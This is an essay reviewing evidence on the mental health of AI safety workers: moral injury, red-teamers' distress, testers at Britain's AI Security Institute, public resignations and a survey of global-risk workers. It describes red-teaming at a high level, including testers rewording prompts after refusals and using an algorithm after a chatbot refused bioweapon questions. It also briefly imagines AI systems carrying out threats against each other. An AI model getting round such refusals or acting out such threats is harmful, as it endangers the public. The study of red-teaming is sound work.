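But the criteria for PTSD have changed. Litz and colleagues point out that the original criteria, in the DSM's third edition, included guilt about what a person had done to survive. A revision dropped it, and the current criteria again include persistent guilt or shame. Litz and colleagues also say the aftermath of moral injury closely resembles the intrusion, avoidance and numbing of PTSD. *Chaplaincy, Spiritual Care and Moral Injury* tries to separate the core symptoms (shame, guilt, loss of trust and a spiritual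 or existential conflict) from secondary ones such as depression, anxiety and reliving the event. Under that scheme, a morally injured person could easily meet the criteria for PTSD and depression too.

Most studies of killing don't settle whether moral injury is a separate condition, because they measured PTSD, depression and drinking but not moral injury itself. In *Killing in combat, mental health symptoms, and suicidal ideation*, symptoms of PTSD and depression accounted for the link between killing and suicidal thinking in Iraq veterans, which leaves little for a separate condition to explain. Among Vietnam veterans, however, researchers found a link that remained after they adjusted for PTSD, depression and substance use. A better test would be whether moral injury scores improve predictions of how people will be doing a year later, compared with using their PTSD and depression scores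 alone.

That test needs a good scale, and researchers don't agree on what the existing ones measure. The Moral Injury Events Scale has nine items, which earlier analyses described by Colon Rivera and colleagues divided in three ways: into transgressions and betrayal; into one's own transgressions, other people's transgressions and betrayal; or into one's own and other people's transgressions, with no separate betrayal factor. In their review of the field, Griffin, Purcell and colleagues (2019) couldn't combine the results because studies measured both events and outcomes so differently. These problems make any estimate of how common moral injury is hard to take very seriously. *Types of decorations* estimates that roughly 5% to 25% of soldiers develop shame, guilt, betrayal or anger from deployment.

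The DSM now covers moral problems under a Z code, as Mattson, VanderWeele and colleagues (2025) explain in *Moral, Religious, or Spiritual Problem*. Clinicians use Z codes for problems that aren't disorders in themselves, so the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health headline *‘Moral injury’ officially recognized as mental health condition* is misleading.

Moral injury seems to be a useful name for one way people come to harm, but the evidence that it is a distinct illness is much weaker.

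### What treatment would have to do

A therapist can show Ehlers and Clark's driver that the road is safer than she thinks, but the soldier may be right that he did something terrible. Litz and colleagues doubt that going over the memory until the distress fades would be enough, because they don't think failing to get used to the memory keeps shame going.

Their treatment has eight steps. The therapist first builds a trusting relationship with the patient and explains the approach. The patient then goes through the event in detail, examines what it has come to mean, and has a dialogue with a "benevolent moral authority", someone whose judgement the patient respects and who wishes them well. The last three steps are making amends and seeking forgiveness, reconnecting with other people, and planning for the long term.

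Each step addresses part of how the injury develops, since the dialogue challenges the soldier's judgment of himself and reconnection reverses his withdrawal. But the treatment's fit with the theory doesn't show that it works. Litz and colleagues proposed the plan in 2009, while they were still running a pilot study in the Marine Corps. Ten years later, Litz and Kerig (2019) wrote in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Moral Injury* that ways of repairing moral injury had received less attention and fewer resources. The plan also offers little to someone whose main complaint is that a leader betrayed her, unless the leader is willing to make amends.

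### Simulated wrongdoing and dangerous employers

Everything from here on is inference from soldiers, drone crews and hospital staff to people in AI safety.

Pendse and colleagues argue that red-teaming could cause moral injury, and note that some red-teamers report persistent guilt. They cite the studies of veterans who killed, and research on slaughterhouse workers, who have trauma symptoms and higher rates of depression and anxiety. These analogies are weak because soldiers and slaughterhouse workers actually kill. A red-teamer who plays a child abuser doesn't hurt any child, and she does it to protect children. She can tell herself "I wrote that because it's my job," which is the kind of explanation that Litz and colleagues expect to protect people. Most red-teamers probably won't suffer moral injury from role-play alone.

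The risk should be higher for a red-teamer who stops believing that explanation. Her reactions may trouble her more than her words do, such as a flash of pride when a prompt finally works. Litz and colleagues include reactions that a person later sees as violating her moral code among the possible causes of moral injury. If a confidentiality agreement or embarrassment keeps her from telling anyone, she can't find out that her friends think no less of her. The drone studies suggest that feeling responsible for real people would add to the danger. She might feel this way if one of her prompts leaked and somebody used it, or if her employer released a model she knew to be unsafe.

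An engineer may believe that her AI company is making a catastrophe more likely. Her actions are real, not pretended, so in this respect she is closer to the soldier. If she thinks a less careful company would otherwise take the lead, that belief justifies her work to her, and she may be fine while she holds it. The danger would come when she stops believing it, because years of work that had seemed responsible could then look like wrongdoing. That might happen after she leaves the company and the colleagues who shared her justification, much as it does for soldiers who return to civilian life.

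An employee could also feel betrayed, depending on how much she had trusted the company's leaders. An engineer who joined because of a promise about safety testing could be badly hurt when the company drops the promise, while a colleague who joined for the salary and never believed it would probably be hurt less.

The main weakness of this comparison is that the catastrophe hasn't happened. The soldier knows who was in the car, and the nurse knows which patient went without. The engineer has at most exposed many people to a risk, and none of these studies shows whether that is enough to cause lasting shame. It may depend on how she thinks about risk. If she believes that imposing a 5% chance of killing everyone is already terrible, she can feel that she has done wrong before any catastrophe happens.

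## What is known about the mental health of AI red-teamers?

Researchers have studied soldiers and drone crews far more thoroughly than red-teamers, and the few studies of red-teamers have mixed findings. In one study, some red-teamers felt worse about themselves the better they did the job. In another, crowdworkers called the work fun. In a third, 20 volunteers became much more distressed within 45 minutes, yet most complained that the session was too short. None of these studies shows what share of professional red-teamers come to harm.

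### A session from start to finish

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into three tasks. The red-teamer takes on a persona, such as a trafficker or an online harasser, invents a plan the persona might use, and judges whether the chatbot's output is harmful.

To test whether a chatbot would write recruitment material for a racist group, a red-teamer might first read the group's websites to learn how its members talk, as an interviewee in *AURA* did with white supremacist blogs. Real people wrote this material and meant it, so she can't comfort herself by thinking that it came from a machine.

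A red-teamer writes to the chatbot in character. When it refuses, she rewords the request and tries again, and the reply she is after may still surprise her. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had crowdworkers do this. At each turn the chatbot gave two replies, and the worker had to read both closely to pick the more harmful one.

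When an attack works, the red-teamer has to document it. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026), participants had to save the whole conversation, mark the decisive passage, rate how harmful it was and explain the rating. The red-teamer has to go slowly back over something she might prefer to forget, and then she picks another persona and starts again.

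Distress could arise during the research, the role-play or the rereading. Nobody seems to have measured it separately at each stage, so we don't know which is worst.

### What AURA's participants reported

Researchers at Microsoft and the University of Minnesota ran *AURA*'s survey and interviews between June and August 2023, and later discussed the results with workers in two workshops. They recruited participants through technology companies and their contractors, which passed on the invitation. The study also covers moderators and data labellers (who sort content into categories, often to train AI models), and few participants did red-teaming.

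| Part of the study | People | Did any red-teaming | Did only red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 67 | 9 | 4 |
| Interviews | 22 | 7 | 1 |
| Workshops | 14 | One described themselves as a volunteer AI tester | Not stated |

The most distinctive finding is that interviewees said the better they were at red-teaming a model, the worse they could feel about having made it produce harmful output. One liked working from a prepared list of prompts because it was reassuring not to have written them. Others were less troubled. One found a walk or a game of Tetris enough after an occasional disturbing image, but thought anyone doing such work for six and a half hours a day should have to take breaks like that. Another didn't feel affected enough to use the support on offer.

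On average, people in the survey rated their sleep between fair and good (3.46 out of 5) and said that nightmares, flashbacks or intrusive thoughts were rare (2.56 out of 7). Worse sleep correlated moderately with more hours of exposure a week (0.36) and with longer stretches of work without a break (0.43). Red-teamers had relatively little exposure by both measures. They typically spent 15 hours a week on such content and an hour and a half a day without a break, compared with three and a half hours without a break for the whole sample. That might protect their sleep, but the averages for sleep and nightmares combine everyone in the survey, most of whom were moderators.

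In the workshops, participants voted on whether the problems the researchers had identified were accurate. They strongly agreed that harmful content causes psychological and physical symptoms. Moral injury was among the three problems they agreed with least, which suggests that the term may not fit how most people in this kind of work see their difficulties. This result doesn't show that red-teamers are safe from moral injury, because almost all the participants were moderators, labellers or managers.

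These findings don't show how common symptoms are among red-teamers. Even if three of nine randomly chosen red-teamers had a symptom, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 70%. These nine weren't a random sample, and people who had already left the work because of how it affected them were unlikely to receive the invitation. The survey also didn't use a scale with a cut-off for PTSD or STS. Red-teaming wasn't yet an established full-time job in 2023, so a specialist who does it all week in 2026 might be considerably worse off than these nine were.

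Pendse and colleagues quote a bleaker account that the philosopher Evan Selinger and the lawyer Brenda Leong published in the *Boston Globe* in January 2024. Selinger and Leong expected to remember one violent image for far too long, and said that the work "takes a deep emotional toll". They suggested a motto for red teams: "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." *AURA* reports the same discomfort with one's own skill, but we can't tell how common such distress is from two people who chose to write about theirs.

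### Anthropic's cheerful crowdworkers

In Anthropic's much larger project, 324 American crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get the company's models to behave badly between November 2021 and June 2022. According to Ganguli and colleagues, surveys and informal feedback showed that the workers enjoyed the task and had no significant negative emotions.

However, the paper's only mood scores come from a different task, in which fifteen people read finished conversations, rated how successful the attacks had been and labelled the kind of harm. After every hundred conversations or so, Anthropic invited them to rate ten feelings from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"), and it received 49 responses. The average was 0.31 for upset, 0.24 each for ashamed, nervous and afraid, and 0.16 for hostile. Scores for the more positive feelings weren't high either, at 1.73 for attentive, 1.33 for active and 0.92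 for inspired, so the reviewers seem to have felt fairly little of anything apart from attentiveness.

An average can also hide a few severe reactions. A score of 0.31 across 49 responses could mean that 15 responses were slightly upset and the rest not at all, or that four were at or near the maximum. Reviewers received the optional survey through a chat channel they shared with the researchers who gave them work. One wrote that they were "Happy to do more of these". That may have been sincere, but someone hoping for more paid work has a reason to sound cheerful.

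Differences in the tasks probably explain much of the contrast with *AURA*. Anthropic's attackers chose their own topics and could avoid anything that upset them, while one of the professionals described *having* to generate sexual content and child endangerment. Most of the crowdworkers' conversations lasted only one to four turns. Some workers reused a template that asked for insulting words, which hardly requires thinking like a racist. Crowdworkers who disliked the task could also stop.

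About 50 of the red-teamers, however, produced some 80% of the attacks, averaging more than 600 each. If harm builds up with repeated red-teaming, it should appear in this group, but the paper doesn't report their mood scores separately.

The two studies also asked about different things. Anthropic asked its reviewers how the tasks they had just completed made them feel, whereas *AURA* asked people how their work affected their lives. The answers could differ even for the same person, who might enjoy a session but feel ashamed of it days later.

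### Forty-five minutes with a prejudiced chatbot

Kim and colleagues come closest to measuring how a red-teaming session affects people. They recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, a group that employers and others often look down on. For 45 minutes, participants tried to make a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, express this prejudice. They rated their distress and mood before and after.

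Distress and negative feelings each rose by about one standard deviation, a large change. Participants also came to think that other people valued their group less. Their positive feelings and individual self-esteem did not clearly change. Five of the 20 reacted in ways that worried the researchers enough to recommend follow-up support. These reactions included a pounding heart, shame, and a feeling that their future might not turn out well. Some participants laughed at first at how blunt the chatbot was, but stopped finding it funny as its replies became more realistic.

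But 14 of them wanted a longer session. People can evidently find red-teaming both upsetting and absorbing, so the cheerful comments from Anthropic's reviewers don't rule out distress.

The study had no comparison group, so it is hard to say what caused the rise. Participants who found the task more frustrating also had a larger increase in negative feelings, so part of the effect may come from struggling under a time limit with a chatbot that wouldn't comply. A second group trying to make the chatbot get its arithmetic wrong would have helped to separate the effect of frustration from that of the task's content.

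The result may overestimate or underestimate the effect on professionals. The chatbot insulted the participants' own group, which probably made the session worse than most. But the researchers had turned away seven applicants who showed signs of heightened arousal and might have reacted most strongly. They offered free counselling for a week afterwards, and no participant reported lasting distress. The study therefore shows that red-teaming can upset people in the short term, but not how it affects someone who does it for a year.

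### Is acting out harm worse than reading about it?

Pendse and colleagues think "interactional labor" is a distinct hazard because red-teamers help create the material that distresses them. They compare each part of the job with a profession that has similar demands.

| Part of the job | Comparison | Harm reported in that profession | What is different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing a malicious user | Actors | Nightmares; mistaking a character's thoughts for their own | Actors may play one character with voice and body for months |
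| Imagining who could get hurt | Therapists | Exhaustion and a sense of futility | Therapists have real clients |
| Recording the output | Conflict photographers | Trauma from what they witness and document | Photographers see real victims and may be in danger |
| Doing it all again | Content moderators | Distress, insomnia and intrusive thoughts | Much of what moderators see happened to real people |

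The comparisons are a sensible way to guess at hazards and remedies, such as the routines actors use to leave a character behind. But this is a position paper with no new measurements, and each of the four professions has something that red-teaming usually lacks. The paper also cites the virtual-reality version of Milgram's experiment, but red-teamers usually work through text, and the text-only group in that experiment showed much less stress.

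Some of the evidence is also weaker than the paper makes it sound. It says that red-teamers report impaired sleep, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and hypervigilance, and cites *AURA* and press reports. But the sleep and nightmare scores in *AURA* come from a sample of mostly other workers, and *AURA* doesn't identify the survey respondents it quotes on guilt and hypervigilance as red-teamers. The paper also says that 93.1% of moderators in the first survey by Spence and colleagues had moderate to severe distress. The correct figure is 34.6%, because the 93.1% also includes people with mild symptoms.

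The main publications are also not independent. Jina Suh of Microsoft Research co-authored *AURA*, the position paper, and the essay by Gillespie and colleagues, and the two later works rely on *AURA* for their accounts of what red-teamers experience. This isn't improper, but a claim that appears in all three may rest on a single set of interviews.

The central claim may still be right. If it is, writing an attack should do more harm than reading the same conversation afterwards, which researchers could test. Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic guessed the opposite. They considered reviewing potentially riskier, and worried about people having to read harmful conversations they had played no part in writing. Unlike a reviewer, an attacker chooses the subject and has some idea of what is coming. Ehlers and Clark's model somewhat supports this view, since it implies that unexpected material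 does more damage.

Anthropic had both attackers and reviewers but reported mood scores only for the reviewers, so the two groups can't be compared. A better test would pair people at random, have one write the attacks and the other read them, and ask both about shame and fear over the following months. It seems quite possible that both sides are right, and that reviewing causes more intrusive images while attacking causes more shame.

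### Contracts and confidentiality

A red-teamer's suffering may depend as much on her employer as on the personas she adopts. In an essay that draws on earlier research, Gillespie and colleagues note that red-teamers include salaried staff, contractors, crowdworkers and volunteers. Salaried staff usually have secure jobs but may not be able to refuse a red-teaming request. Companies are also moving the work to outside firms, often overseas, where staff have weaker legal protection and fewer prospects. At a hackers' convention in 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers attacked chatbots with only the support that the organisers chose to provide.

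Many red-teamers sign confidentiality agreements. Companies have good reasons to keep working attacks secret, but a worker may think the agreement prevents her from telling her partner why she is upset. That isolation could deepen any shame she feels. Confidentiality also helps explain why there is so little evidence about red-teamers' mental health. Measuring their distress could also create evidence for a lawsuit against the company, and staff could see the questions as surveillance.

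*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reports interviews with 17 people in China whose work involved red-teaming or was closely related to it. Some found the work meaningful, one of them because he was testing systems rather than stealing from them. Others described conflict with management. A red-teamer at an outside firm said his team's attacks had angered leaders so much that they ordered a halt, because "They want the blue team to win" (the blue team is the defenders). A worker who learns that her managers would rather not know about the flaws she finds could feel betrayed in the way Shay described.

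Ren and colleagues also found that the burden fell disproportionately on marginalised groups, especially where organisations gave little support. An interviewee in *AURA* wanted a varied team, because people notice different harms, but warned that repeatedly seeing offensive material about oneself can have a long-term effect. The Korean results make that a reasonable worry, and the people best able to recognise a prejudice may also be those most hurt by testing for it.

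### What laboratories say they provide

Anthropic's 2022 paper describes its precautions in unusual detail. Anthropic warned workers about the content, told them to stay within their own risk tolerance, and encouraged them to take breaks and alternate with less harmful tasks. Reviewers could preview a conversation and skip it. They also had hourly pay and a chat channel where they could talk to one another and to the researchers.

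The reviewers whose moods Anthropic reported had more protection than most of the attackers. The professionals it consulted had recommended paying people for their time, because quotas add to stress, but Anthropic paid the great majority of attackers for each set of five conversations.

According to Pendse and colleagues, OpenAI's 2024 account of how it works with outside red-teamers mentions mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent. Four of Meta's red-teamers asked companies to "be kind to your red teams!" in a conference talk the same year. Both statements are at least two years old, and red-teaming has changed a great deal since.

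A list of services doesn't show who uses them, either. Everyone who answered the *AURA* survey had access to professional support, and 72% had used it, but only five of the nine red-teamers had. The lower rate could reflect reluctance, but with so few people it could easily be chance, since two more users would have put red-teamers ahead of the rest. In the interviews, one person said that well-being sessions were not for contractors' staff.

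Unused support is also hard to interpret. Nobody visited the on-call therapists at the 2023 convention, and the organisers took this as a sign of safety. Gillespie and colleagues object that people may stay away because of stigma or fear for their jobs.

### What automation leaves for people

Companies increasingly use AI systems to attack other AI systems. One model writes thousands of harmful prompts, another answers them, and a third grades the answers. In principle, no one has to see most of the results.

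This could help by reducing both how much harmful text people read and how much they write. Writing less of it may matter more if shame about one's own imagination is a large part of the problem. One interviewee was glad to use a prepared list of prompts, which suggests that even a simple tool can make people feel less responsible for the words.

Pendse and colleagues fear that automation could instead make the work left for people more disturbing. Automated attackers learn from existing examples, so they may miss strange or extreme cases that are rare in their training data, and people would then have to look for those cases themselves. Gillespie and colleagues add that managers who believe a machine does the job may stop paying to support the people who remain.

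The effect of automation depends on how the employer uses the time it saves. Suppose a red-teamer handles 100 conversations a day, ten of them severe, and a machine takes over 80 of the mild ones. Half of her remaining 20 conversations are severe, but she still sees only ten severe cases a day and could spend the rest of her time on something else. If her manager instead gives her another 80 conversations with the same mix, she will see 50 severe cases. Automation would reduce her exposure to the worst material only if the machine could also handle some of the severe cases.

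So far there is little evidence about which of these is happening. Ren and colleagues asked 15 red-teamers about automated tools, and 11 had high hopes for them but didn't rely on them, partly because the tools didn't suit their work. In 2023 some of the workers in *AURA* were confident that no machine could replace their judgement. Both groups were talking about much weaker models than today's, which can probably do much of what they thought only people could. An employer could find out by recording how many severe conversations each person reads in a week, before and after introducing a new tool. Almost any tool would look like an improvement if the employer counted only the total.

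## What is known about people who study AI catastrophe and s-risks?

Automation can spare red-teamers some distressing conversations, but it does little for people whose distress comes from believing that AI could kill everyone. The public evidence about these people is largely news reports, resignation statements and a small survey.

### Leave and counselling at the AI Security Institute

On 22 September 2026 the *Financial Times* published an article headlined "AI staff complain of mental toll over fears of threat to society". The people it covered included staff at Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that researches and tests advanced AI. *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* ("Are we making a monster?"; 이, 2026), an account of the article in South Korea's *Electronic Times*, reports that several of the institute's staff had taken leave because of mental health difficulties or had seen a professional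 counsellor. The claim rests on the accounts of four unnamed people, who spoke of intense testing before new models were released and of the technology spreading and improving faster than expected.

The testing can be grim as well as intense. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of the institute's experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make a biological weapon. When the chatbot refused, they used a custom algorithm.

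The four people attributed the toll to both overwork and fear, though the headline mentions only fear. The two are hard to separate at this institute because each new model brings a rush of work and may also frighten the testers by how much better it is than the last one. A tester who sleeps badly in the week before a release could be overworked, frightened, or frightened because he is too overworked to test the model properly.

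"Several" is also hard to interpret. If five people in an organisation of 200 took leave for stress, that 2.5% might not be unusual for any office with deadlines. But government staff working on secret or sensitive tests may be reluctant to say they are struggling, so four people may not have known of every case. The report is good evidence that some testers had serious difficulties, but it doesn't show how many did or why.

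### What people said when they left AI companies

Two weeks earlier, Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, that he resigned because he was concerned that AI could cause human extinction. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, so studying catastrophe was not his job. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) calls him a low-level employee who had been at Anthropic for four months, and reports that his warning drew 142 million views on X.

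*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon's post accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. The same justification could protect an engineer from moral injury for as long as she believes it, but Coxon evidently didn't think it was good enough.

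Coxon's post is mainly an argument about what companies should do, and someone could make that argument without being distressed. The post therefore doesn't establish that he is suffering from fear, even though he thinks people may die, or from moral injury, even though he thinks the companies he worked for did wrong. Fortune (2026) notes that sceptics see such warnings as a way to make AI products seem all-powerful, and that Coxon denied his was a "marketing stunt".

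His former colleagues' replies also suggest a considered disagreement about whether to stay. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on getting AI systems to do what people intend), agreed that staff fear AI could kill everyone. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, another team leader there, added that more senior employees were more worried. Both still worked at Anthropic when they wrote this. People who agree about the danger can still make different choices, and how much they are suffering can't be inferred from either choice.

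The belief is also common enough not to need a psychological explanation. Nolan reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow automated AI development. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a later survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems.

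Statements from February 2026 were more varied. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) quotes Hieu Pham, an OpenAI employee, who wrote that "I finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing". His statement expresses fear but doesn't show how long it lasted. Zoe Hitzig left OpenAI over advertising on ChatGPT, not extinction. She feared the ads would let the company manipulate people who had confided in the chatbot, according to Al Jazeera's *Why are experts sounding the alarm on AI risks?* The same article mentions seven departures from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Press accounts that count all of these as one exodus of frightened staff combine quite different decisions.

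Sharma, a researcher who left Anthropic that month, came closest to describing moral injury. In his departure letter, as quoted by My Privacy Blog, an anonymous and not very authoritative site, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" in himself, the company and society. He was describing complicity, which Coxon mostly was not. But a farewell letter can't show whether such feelings lasted, as they would have to in moral injury.

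The distinction affects what kind of help is useful. Someone who is afraid may want help with sleep, and someone who feels ashamed may need to talk to a person they respect. Someone who thinks the company is racing recklessly wants it to stop, and will probably be insulted by an offer of counselling.

### A survey of people who work on global risks

People who resign publicly are those unhappy enough to leave and confident enough to say so. Surveys can also reach people who stay. Spencer Greenberg, who runs the psychology website Clearer Thinking, described one such survey on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation focused on large global problems. His team surveyed people working on existential risks (risks of human extinction or something comparably bad), AI, animal welfare and building the community around effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good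 as possible. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. Most were aged 25 to 45 and had been in their field for less than ten years.

Very few respondents seemed to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depression, but most found the work psychologically hard. The median respondent chose six items from a list of possible difficulties.

| Difficulty connected with the work | Share who reported it |
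|---|---|
| Switching off or keeping boundaries | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough) | 60% |
| Some experience of burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Depression or hopelessness | 29% |
| Relationship difficulties | 28% |
| Fear of death, their own or other people's | 22% |

In addition, 52% said that such difficulties did at least moderate harm to their effectiveness, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

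These numbers are less precise than they look. Even if 80 people answered and they were a random sample, the true figure for anxiety could be anywhere from 43% to 65%. The sample wasn't random, and like the open survey of moderators, this one may have attracted people who were struggling and missed those who had left.

The list may have raised the percentages, since ticking a box takes less conviction than writing a sentence. When asked to describe their difficulties in their own words, about 9% of respondents mentioned fear of death, compared with the 22% who had ticked it, and about 13% mentioned loneliness or relationships. The percentages from the written answers may be too low, because people tend to write about whatever troubles them most and leave out the rest.

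Nearly half had thought about leaving or cutting back, though hardly any had a disorder. Greenberg's explanation is that people can struggle a good deal without meeting the criteria for anxiety disorder or depression. That is plausible, since ordinary exhaustion could make someone think about leaving. But a person with intrusive images of a catastrophe, or with shame about their employer, could also score low on questionnaires about general anxiety and depression. The results Greenberg describes don't show how common secondary traumatic stress or moral injury is.

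The survey also came before the autumn's resignations, so it would not reflect any effect of the events of September. Rodriguez, who interviewed Greenberg, says they recorded the interview on 12 and 15 June 2026.

Not everybody found the work harmful. A couple of respondents complained that the survey gave them no way to report that the work had improved their mental health. Others said their anxiety fell once they began doing something about the problem, because even a small task was easier to bear than passive dread. The main pandemic study by Łyś and colleagues had similar results. However, people who have given up a lot for a job would like to believe that it helps them, which may bias these reports.

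### What therapists hear

Before the interview, Rodriguez spoke to a couple of therapists who mainly treat people working on existential risks. Therapists see only people who seek therapy, so their accounts can't be used to estimate how common any problem is, but are more useful for understanding how distress can develop.

Some people start with a high, feeling that they have learned something important that few others know and that they can help. Rodriguez says this happened to her. Later, some settle into what she describes as a permanent low-grade emergency. They check the news compulsively and feel unable to stop working while the danger remains. After some years this can turn into burnout, or into a cycle of frantic effort and collapse. Other patients lose hope and conclude that nothing they do matters.

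Greenberg suggests a reason the checking doesn't calm anyone. A friend of his is terrified of flying but flies regularly, studying the weather before each flight and cancelling if it looks doubtful. The friend learns only that flying is safe when the forecast is perfect and he has checked it, so he stays afraid of flying in general. Someone who reads every AI announcement in case it is the terrible one may be doing something similar. She gets through the day, credits her vigilance, and feels she has to be vigilant again the next day. Avoidance has much the same effect on Ehlers and Clark's driver.

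Rodriguez points out that the comparison with flying is limited, because flying is quite safe and the world may not be. But reading dozens of posts in an evening doesn't make the world any safer. Greenberg guesses that at least 97% of such checks reveal no new danger and only remind people of one they already knew about. He has no data for that number, but the general point seems right.

The therapists also described strain in patients' relationships. Friends and relatives may think a patient is alarmist or has joined a cult. Relationships with colleagues can be harder still, because colleagues share the fear but disagree about what to do about it. Someone who thinks safety jobs at AI companies speed up the catastrophe may believe that a friend in such a job is helping to end the world. Rodriguez understood from the therapists that some patients could no longer relate well to some of their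 closest friends.

Major life decisions can also become difficult. Rodriguez says she had to grieve for the part of her that wanted to work 80 hours a week before she could accept her decision to have a child. This is one person's account, but it describes a kind of difficulty that a depression questionnaire would not detect.

### Researchers who study s-risks

S-risk research is mostly reading, arguing and writing. Researchers study how suffering on an enormous scale could arise. It might be a side effect of an economic process, the work of a cruel ruler, or the result of powerful AI systems carrying out threats against each other. Researchers then ask which of these causes is most likely and what anyone could do now to prevent it. The victims might be people, animals or, if they can suffer, AI systems. A researcher may spend a month on a game theory problem about why two bargainers fail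 to reach a deal, and picture the victims only when writing the introduction.

Greenberg's percentages combine several fields, so they can't show whether people who study AI catastrophe and s-risks do better or worse than people in the others. We can only infer their particular difficulties from related kinds of work.

Some of the usual comforts about extinction don't help with s-risks. Greenberg mentions two old arguments against fearing death. One is that nobody minded not existing before they were born. The other is that death can't harm the living, because it hasn't happened yet, or the dead, because nobody is left to harm. Both arguments depend on the victim feeling nothing, but the victims of an s-risk would be alive and suffering. A researcher who has accepted her own death, or even human extinction, may therefore still be distressed by s-risks.

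The group in the survey most similar to s-risk researchers is probably people who work on animal welfare, who also think about suffering on a vast scale. Greenberg calls the amount of animal suffering staggering and says that just thinking about it can be disturbing. But unlike s-risks, factory farms exist now, and campaigners can watch footage from them. If watching recorded suffering is the main hazard, s-risk researchers should be safer than these campaigners.

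Isolation could well be worse for s-risk researchers than for those who study extinction. A researcher who worries about extinction can explain it to her parents as something they have seen in films. An s-risk researcher has to explain that she worries about something she considers worse than extinction, which may be unlikely and may happen to beings that don't exist yet. She might reasonably just say that she works in computing. Greenberg advises talking about how the work feels instead of trying to win the argument about the facts, since a friend can sympathise with a bad day without accepting a forecast. That might work better for her than for most people, because so few of her friends will ever agree with her about the risks.

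### Rival explanations of the distress

The survey gives only moderate support to the obvious explanation that the content of the work is upsetting because it involves thinking about everyone dying. Fear of death was the least common of the nine difficulties that Greenberg reported, and the most common was trouble switching off, which people in other jobs, such as accountants, also have. The content could still do harm less directly. One respondent explained that because the need is effectively unlimited, "no amount of work registers as enough". On that account, a researcher works until midnight because she thinks the end of the world might be prevented, and then lies awake thinking about her work rather than the catastrophe itself.

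Short timelines, meaning a belief that the catastrophe is only a few years off, could make all this worse. People who expect disaster by 2030 may wonder whether to save for retirement, and parents may work out how old their children will be by then. Coxon wrote that the teams building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If timelines matter a lot, distress should rise as people's forecasts shorten and fall as they lengthen. S-risk researchers could help show whether timelines matter more than the content of the research, because some of the futures they study are far off. If content matters most, they should be among the most distressed people in the field. If timelines matter most, those who expect s-risks only in the distant future should be less distressed than colleagues who expect extinction soon.

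Workload probably explains more of the burnout than people in the field would like. The best comparison is Segal and Rachitsky's *How tech workers are feeling in 2026* (2026), a survey of about 6,000 technology workers. Huxiu's *科技从业者情绪调查* (2026), a Chinese summary of the survey, reports that 54.7% had at least moderate burnout, up from 44.7% a year earlier. Greenberg's 59% includes anyone with some experience of burnout, which is a lower threshold, so people who work on global risks may be no more burnt out than technology workers in general. Technology workers' greatest fear was having to do more work for the same pay. KQED's *AI Is Making Tech Workers ‘Anxious and Overworked,’ New Report Says* likewise reports that technology employees surveyed by an Oakland non-profit had more work and more stress because of AI.

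Those comparisons cover only burnout and stress. They don't explain guilt, for example, and it seems unlikely that 56% of app developers feel guilty about doing so little for the world.

Job insecurity may cause some of the distress among AI safety staff, though it is easy to overlook because parts of the field are well funded. Many people enter through fellowships that last a few months, then have to apply for another fellowship, a grant or one of a limited number of permanent jobs. After several rounds of this, people might doubt that they are good enough, whatever they think about extinction. Young academics, whose careers are similar, have similar complaints. But insecurity can't explain everyone's distress, since senior staff with secure, lucrative jobs also say they are afraid.

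The community around the work could help or hurt. Greenberg says that at some social events in the San Francisco Bay Area he couldn't have any conversation that wasn't about AI. He also thinks people sometimes compete over who can drive themselves hardest, because they expect others to admire it. Rodriguez admits that she wants people to think she works hard, and that this has little to do with doing good. When colleagues are also flatmates and friends, people may have nowhere to go where their worth doesn't depend on their work. Yet those colleagues may also be the only people who understand the work, and among content moderators, support from coworkers was associated with lower distress.

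The remaining possibility is that the field attracts people who were already anxious or unusually sensitive to other people's suffering. Greenberg says he has been a worrier all his life and used to spoil his own weekends with it, so AI can't have caused it. Anxious people might well notice dangers that others ignore and then choose careers in preventing them. However, personality surveys haven't found effective altruists especially neurotic, and frightening ideas and uncertain grants could just as easily put anxious people off. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) examined personality traits among about 125 alignment researchers. Surveys like this can describe people already in the field, but those who score high on anxiety now may have scored low before they joined.

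Overwork seems the most likely main cause of distress, with the stakes making it hard to stop working. Terror of catastrophe itself probably affects a minority, perhaps severely. This judgement rests on the causes people tick on a list, and people don't always know why they feel bad. Researchers may also prefer to blame their exhaustion on the risk of catastrophe because that sounds better than blaming a demanding manager.

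### What data would separate them

The explanations predict different things, so fairly ordinary studies could test them.

| Comparison | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Applicants who only just got into a fellowship and those who only just missed, questioned before the decision and a year later | Whether the work changes people or attracts people who are already anxious |
| Safety researchers and finance staff at one AI company who give the same probability of catastrophe | Whether studying the danger adds anything to believing in it |
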